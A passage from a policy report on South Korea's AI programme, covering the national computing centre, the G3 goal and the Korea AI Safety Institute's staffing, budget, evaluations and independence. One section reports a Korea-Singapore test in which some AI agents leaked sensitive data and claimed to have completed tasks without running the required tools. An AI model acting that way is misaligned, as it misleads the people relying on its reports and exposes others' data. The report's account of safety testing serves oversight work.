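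The Samsung SDS consortium chose Haenam, on the south-western coast, which has land and renewable energy. MSIT signed the agreement on 11 May 2026 and put the investment at 2.5 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. The consortium's other members include Naver Cloud, Kakao, KT and Samsung Electronics. The joint company, Korea AI Computing Center, started in June, and construction began on 3 August.

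Han (2026) reports in *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* that the centre has a confirmed 40-megawatt power supply and should hold 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028. Customers are due to get some computing capacity in 2027, but from an existing Samsung SDS data centre. Korean-designed chips are included in a research zone for testing, a modest role compared with the half share the ministries wanted in February 2025.

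On the day construction began, MSIT officials said that even the 15,000 GPUs were a planning target that could change with demand, and that they had not settled on a type of chip, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026). They also had not decided how much of the centre public users would get, although they intended to give priority to government projects and research. Flexibility about the chips makes sense because they improve every year, but the undecided public share is a more serious gap, since access for researchers and small companies was a main reason for using state money.

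### Focus or slogan

Supporters of the goal can point out that it survived the change of government and that Lee spent more on it. Within five months of Yoon's speech, the government had a computing plan with quantities and dates, and the GPUs followed. According to Money Today (2026), Ha Jung-woo said in September 2026 that GPU supply was the most effective achievement of the successor committee's first year and that startups were very pleased. Ha was judging his own committee's work, but the 13,000 chips do exist, compared with about 2,000 H100s in Korea in 2023.

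It is less certain that the goal caused this. The ministries presented the February plan as a response to DeepSeek, and a government worried about falling behind might have bought GPUs even if it had no ranking in mind.

Critics can point out that the G3 goal has no test for whether it has been met. Korea was already third on some measures when Yoon announced the goal, and it remains near the bottom on others, so a minister can claim success at almost any time. The 65 trillion won investment figure had no published baseline. Lee's version has drawn similar complaints. In August 2025, critics called his planning committee's AI programme repetitive and merely declaratory, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Policy Planning Committee's 'AI Action Plan' Falls Short*.

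The record supports each view for different parts of the programme. The government delivered where it set a quantity, a budget and a buyer, as with the 10,000 GPUs. The targets for private investment, unicorns and specialists had no such backing, and there is little sign that they influenced anyone's decisions. The computing centre falls in between, with a budget and a builder but a completion date of 2028, a year after Yoon's deadline for reaching the top three.

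## The Korea AI Safety Institute: mandate, leadership and independence

Korea AISI began with eight people on loan from ETRI. When it opened on 27 November 2024, the plan was to have 18 staff by January and about 30 eventually, The Asia Business Daily reported. MSIT had presented a similar plan in October, according to the newspaper's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. Under that plan, the institute would start with ten people from ETRI and some secondees from elsewhere, then recruit about 20 people from 2025.

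The institute is a unit of ETRI and works from the fourth floor of the Global R&D Center in Pangyo. It opened with three divisions, covering safety policy, model evaluation, and safety technology research.

MSIT appointed Kim Myuhng-joo (also spelled Myung-joo), a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, as the first director on 12 November 2024, two weeks before the institute opened. MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes him as an expert in ethical and trustworthy AI with three computer science degrees from Seoul National University. He was still director on 19 November 2026, when he looked back on the institute's first two years in ZDNet Korea's *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026).

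At the opening ceremony, 24 organisations joined the institute in a Korea AI Safety Consortium. The official launch release, *AI Safety Institute launched as Korea's AI Research Hub* (2024), lists six universities, five public research bodies and 13 companies, including Naver, Kakao, Samsung Electronics and LG AI Research. Members agreed to develop a framework for identifying, evaluating and reducing risks, and to work together on policy and technology. The consortium linked the very small institute to the developers of Korean models. It also meant that the institute would be testing its own research partners' products, as it later did with Kakao.

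### The mandate on risk

The institute's view of risk, as set out in its launch release, is wider than the National AI Committee's. The release lists technical limitations, human misuse and "potential loss of control over AI" as sources of danger. The Asia Business Daily's launch-day report gives malfunctions and bias as examples of technical limitations, hacking and deepfakes as examples of misuse, and AI that copies itself, AI weapons and superintelligence as examples of loss of control.

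On the institute's website, *AI Safety Assessment* is more specific about what evaluators should look for, mentioning models that could help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight. According to the institute's *AI Safety Policy*, the policy division advises on AI safety, has a role in responding to national security risks, and supports the committee's Safety and Trust subcommittee.

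The launch documents did not rank these risks, and Kim's early priorities were closer to the committee's. The first evaluations he promised were on deepfakes, because the government had already budgeted for them in 2025. According to The Korea Times, he also said he had spoken with European officials about possible regulatory exemptions for Korean firms entering the European market.

### A partner to companies

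At the ceremony Kim called the institute "not a regulatory body but a collaborative organization". Its job was to help Korean AI companies by reducing the risks that held them back abroad.

Kim took the same position two years later, telling ZDNet Korea that the institute cannot approve or stop a release. It tests a model and reports its findings, which the company and the government use to decide whether to release the model or restrict its dangerous functions. Kim also said that testing in Korea should not become an extra burden. He wants other countries to accept Korean results so that companies do not have to repeat similar tests in every market.

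This arrangement makes some practical sense because the institute cannot require companies to hand over their models, so it needs them to see some benefit in testing. MSIT already has powers of inspection under the AI Basic Act and could act on the institute's findings. But a voluntary system is weakest when a company has a worrying model, because that company has the least reason to invite testers in.

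### Tests and results

The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and the types of tests used, but not the scores, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026).

Until June 2026, the main exception to this secrecy was Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, which the institute evaluated with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body. MSIT announced on 29 December 2025 that Kanana had scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models were more than a year old by then, so the result shows little about how Kanana compared with the best models of the time.

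The institute also tested models from the government's project to build Korean foundation models, the competition backed by state-funded GPUs. The test scores were still unpublished in June 2026. People in the industry suspected the institute was reluctant to expose a gap between Korean models and those from big foreign companies. MSIT runs the project and oversees the institute, so a bad result would have embarrassed the ministry as well as the developer.

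Kim also mentions checks that the institute helped carry out before Kakao and the National Assembly deployed AI, but he gives no results. Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported in August that South Korea had no procedure for verifying models before release. The two accounts are probably compatible, because Kim is describing checks before deployment rather than release. The Assembly can have an AI system checked before its staff use it, even if the underlying model has been public for months.

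#### The joint test with Singapore

The most informative result so far comes from a test of whether AI agents leak data, which Korea AISI and Singapore's safety institute ran in the first half of 2026. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by running programs and using outside services. The institutes published a detailed report on 15 June.

Even when testers gave ordinary instructions, some agents misjudged the situation and looked up, passed on or disclosed sensitive information when they should not have. Agents that were good at their tasks were not reliably careful with data. Some also claimed to have finished a job when they had not run the required tools. These findings are useful to people who build or buy agents, but the report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so buyers cannot use it to choose between products.

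The report marked a change of policy. Kim said in June that the institute would publish nearly everything from future evaluations unless the company concerned refused, and that it might withhold some models' names on request. Companies can therefore still block publication of the results that would damage them most.

#### How the tests are changing

In October 2026 evaluators were testing Korean and foreign models for cyberattack skills, risks to national security and autonomous behaviour, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. Kim says a fixed set of questions no longer reveals enough about such systems, so testers have to put an agent in a virtual environment and watch it work through a whole task with several tools. In hacking tests, they once gave a model separate security puzzles, but now they need to see whether it can find a weakness, get into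 a system and reach a target. These runs take longer, and testers have to repeat them, which uses more computing power.

The institute's second reason for doing its own tests is that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a good score in a foreign test does not guarantee that it will be safe for Korean users.

The institute's work on weapons risks has mostly been an exchange of methods. From 26 to 29 January 2026, the US State Department held a workshop there on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, with particular attention to biology. About 30 people from Korea AISI met 11 Americans from the State Department, two national laboratories and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American safety institute. Korea AISI presented a method for mapping AI risks, tests of agents in sealed-off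 environments, and software that automatically writes test prompts on CBRN threats, according to Korea AI Safety Institute's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). The account contains no test results for any model, which is understandable for this subject but makes the work hard for outsiders to judge.

Kim is now extending the institute's work to harm that has already happened. On 12 November 2026, the institute and MSIT launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and dangerous cases. Kim plans to open a public reporting website in early 2027 at the soonest.

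### Staff, computers and budget

Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, obtained figures on the institute's resources from MSIT and the institute itself. 김 (2026) reported them on 28 September in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, alongside figures for three other countries. The number of British technical staff comes from the British institute's published figures.

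| | Korea | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6 technical evaluators | About 200, over 100 of them technical | 34, to grow to 80 | 31, to grow to 60 in 2026 and about 200 later |
| Computing | 5 GPU servers, 2 of them rented | Priority access to £1.5 billion of national computing resources | Not given | Not given |
| Budget, billion won | 8.9 | About 121.6 | About 23.2 | Over 80, including a supplementary budget |

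Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compares Korea's six staff with Britain's 200 in its headline. But the six are the technical members of one division, which also has a legal specialist, while the 200 are the whole British institute. Judging by attendance at the January workshop, Korea AISI has about 30 people in all. That is far fewer than Britain has, but it may be close to the current American and Japanese numbers if those count everyone. Only about a fifth of the Korean staff test models, which is the more serious finding.

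The budgets do not cover the same work either. Korea AISI pays for policy research as well as testing. It has translated the International AI Safety Report into Korean, and it publishes a quarterly forecast that analyses keywords in news coverage, the third of which came out in February 2026 (Korea AI Safety Institute, *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간*, 2026). Japan's institute has put much of its effort into evaluation guides, red-teaming manuals and free testing software (AISI Japan, *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*). Japan's figure also includes "related" spending, which may go beyond the institute. Britain's institute is the best comparison for the work Lee has in mind because it concentrates on testing advanced models. Its budget is nearly 14 times Korea AISI's, a gap too large for accounting differences to explain.

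The shortage of computers is the oddest of the three, because the government has bought 13,000 GPUs for other users. A GPU server usually holds eight chips, so five servers would have about 40. Lee's office said that with its current equipment the institute could not properly test models with trillions of parameters or models without safeguards. The government plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, as 박 (2026) reported in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*.

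### The dispute over independence

Lee wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over hiring. He argues that its position under ETRI makes it harder to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently.

The recruitment argument has some support. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Career* directs job applicants to ETRI's recruitment website. On the institute's opening day, The Asia Business Daily described the link to ETRI as a limitation and noted that British salaries reportedly reached 200 million won a year. A director who could set pay and choose staff would be more likely to attract people whom AI companies also want.

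There is less evidence that ETRI interferes with evaluations. The reports of Lee's argument give no case in which ETRI or MSIT changed or blocked a result. There is still a potential conflict of interest, because MSIT both promotes Korean AI models and oversees the body that tests them. The unpublished scores from the foundation model project are a reason to take it seriously.

MSIT does not appear to have publicly answered Lee's proposal. It chose ETRI in 2024 after officials visited the British, American and Japanese institutes. The launch release describes the institute as an organisation dedicated to AI safety inside a larger laboratory.

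The ministry could reasonably defend keeping the institute within ETRI. ETRI supplied the first staff, which helped the institute open about six months after the AI Seoul Summit. A separate agency of 30 people would need its own administrators for pay, purchasing and legal matters, and might have to cut testers' posts to fund them. The foreign examples also weaken Lee's case, since the British and American institutes are both part of government. Britain got ahead with money, well-paid specialists and strong political support.

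Lee also had no obvious bill to attach his proposal to when he made it. Members of the Assembly had filed nine amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes bills on agents, training data, labels and workers' rights, among other subjects, but none on the institute's status.

### Access to models before release

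Kim says the main task ahead is getting access to models so the institute can test them before release. Companies do not grant that access simply because the institute wants it. He says Korea must improve its testing skills while securing access through diplomacy and regulation.

On 17 June 2026 the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI, which already had similar agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. The two sides agreed to share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and to exchange technical information for tests that reflect the Korean language and society. They left specific projects and dates to later talks, according to ZDNet Korea's *"고위험 AI 안전성 강화"…정부, 오픈AI와 협력 확대* (2026). MSIT signed agreements with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic on 18 June. The Anthropic agreement includes plans to red-team AI agents. The published descriptions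 of the three agreements do not mention a right to test models before release.

AI companies already give Britain's institute new models to test before release, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까* (2026). British researchers were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, has cited Britain's specialist institute and good relations with Washington as reasons for the country to lead on international safety standards. Korea could build up its own institute, but its relations with Washington depend partly on the United States.

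The US government can also block access to a model entirely. It imposed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Ha Jung-woo of the National AI Strategy Committee warned in August that such controls could return at any time, as Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. Even a Korean institute with full legal independence would be subject to such controls.

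Independence would help the institute most with hiring. It would not by itself bring in more money, because the government would still propose the budget and the Assembly would still vote on it. The institute also doesn't need independence to get more computing power, since MSIT could give it some of the GPUs the ministry has already bought. Independence would more clearly help the institute publish freely, provided that the new law also limited the companies' veto.

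Its effect on access would be indirect. Better testers would give foreign companies more reason to cooperate. A separate institute could also reassure companies that might hesitate to hand an unreleased model to a laboratory under a ministry trying to build competitors. This matters for Kim's most ambitious idea, that Korea could test American and Chinese models if the two countries will not let each other inspect them. In 김 (2026), *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, he called this a hope rather than a plan and said that Korea would first need stronger AI technology and testing skills.

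Access to Korean models is an easier problem. MSIT could require testing before release as a condition of its support for the foundation model project. The Assembly would have to pass a law to require it of other companies. One of the bills filed in August, by Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models. Lawmakers could add a testing requirement to that bill and still leave the institute inside ETRI.
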